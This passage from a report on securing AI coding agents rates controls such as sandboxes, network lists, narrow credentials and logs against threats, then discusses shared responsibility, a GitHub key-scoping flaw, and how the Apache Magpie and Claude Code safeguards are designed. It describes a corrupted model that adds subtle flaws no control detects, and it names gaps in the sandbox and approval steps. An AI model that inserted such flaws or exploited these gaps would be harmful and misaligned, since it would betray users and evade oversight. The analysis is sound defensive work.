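| Changed component: a tool secretly sends documents to its author | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits | No effect | Detects | No effect |
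| Corrupted weights: add a subtle flaw to code | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits | No effect | Limits |
| Deceived operator: send customer data to an attacker | Limits | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits | Detects | No effect |

Several of these ratings are debatable:

- **Deleting a database.** Credentials prevent this only if the task can manage with a read-only key. The network list has no effect because the agent needs to reach the database to do its work.
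- **Stealing login keys.** The sandbox and separate credentials both fail if someone has saved a key in the project itself.
- **A changed tool.** The tool needs the documents to do its job, so the sandbox has to let it read them. The network list can stop a local tool from sending them elsewhere, but a remote server already has them. Pinning the reviewed version would be a more direct defence for a local tool.
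- **A flaw in code.** The logs record the edit, but it looks like any other. Version control lets the team restore the earlier code once somebody finds the flaw.
- **A deceived operator.** The proxy, the network list and staged changes help only if this operator can't override them alone. Narrow credentials may keep the agent from reading the whole customer database.

None of these controls prevents or detects the flaw that the corrupted model adds, because the flaw is in code that the team asked for, and restricting the agent's access can't improve the code it writes.

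### Who has to act

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among several groups. Model developers should work on defences against prompt injection and poisoned memory. Deployers, who offer agents to users, should provide sandboxes, narrow permissions, monitoring and, where appropriate, logs. Outside services that agents use, such as online shops, may be able to check what an agent is authorised to do. Users decide how much access to grant, and an agent with more access can do more damage.

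The brief defines a fifth group, tool and harness providers, but lists no specific duties for it. This is a serious omission because only a harness maker can make a Git command wait until the user accepts the trust prompt, or make the harness check that a plugin matches its pin. A developer who installs a coding agent on a laptop is both deployer and user, and often has no security team to help with either role.

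Noma's test shows how responsibility for a problem can be split between GitHub and its customers. Customers choose which repositories a workflow can read, but GitHub writes the instructions and sets the defaults. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma considered the flaw impossible to fix in code and proposed a documentation warning about sharing keys between repositories, which GitHub had not added when the article appeared. Forkast reports that GitHub recommends keys limited to a single repository. Customers who never read that advice would be safer if single-repository keys were the default.

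### What the controls cost

Setting up these controls takes work. Apache Magpie's users have to install extra software on Linux, edit their shell's start-up file and merge several blocks of settings, although the project provides guided steps. The amount of work also depends on the cloud service. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* found that, as of late 2026, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service had no ready-made sandbox or built-in network rules based on site names, so its customers have to install and maintain their own.

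The controls also break legitimate tasks. A strict network list stops an agent from fetching documentation, and a task that relied on a key in the developer's shell fails once the wrapper removes it. Coding tasks need the compilers and other programs already on GitHub's machines, so GitHub had to make some of the machines' folders visible inside the agent's container.

Potiuk considered running the whole agent in a virtual machine or container and acknowledged that this gives the strongest isolation. Apache Magpie's standard setup uses neither, because developers would lose easy access to their usual editor and stored passwords. That choice is reasonable for a maintainer's own project, but much less reasonable for a stranger's project, where start-up code is the main danger.

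Approval fatigue shaped Apache Magpie's design too. An earlier version of its rules required approval whenever the agent used GitHub's command-line tool, even to read a bug report. Potiuk estimates that a check across 30 projects could produce 100 approval prompts. The project now offers two commands, a read-only one that runs without approval and one that can write but needs approval. The read-only command refuses every write before it reads any settings, so an attacker can't enable writes by editing them.

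Claude Code also lets the agent ask to run a single command outside the sandbox. Potiuk decided against blocking these requests completely, because developers sometimes need them to install software and would probably disable a check that stopped them. Apache Magpie instead shows a red warning above the approval prompt, which leaves the decision to an operator who may already have approved dozens of commands that day.
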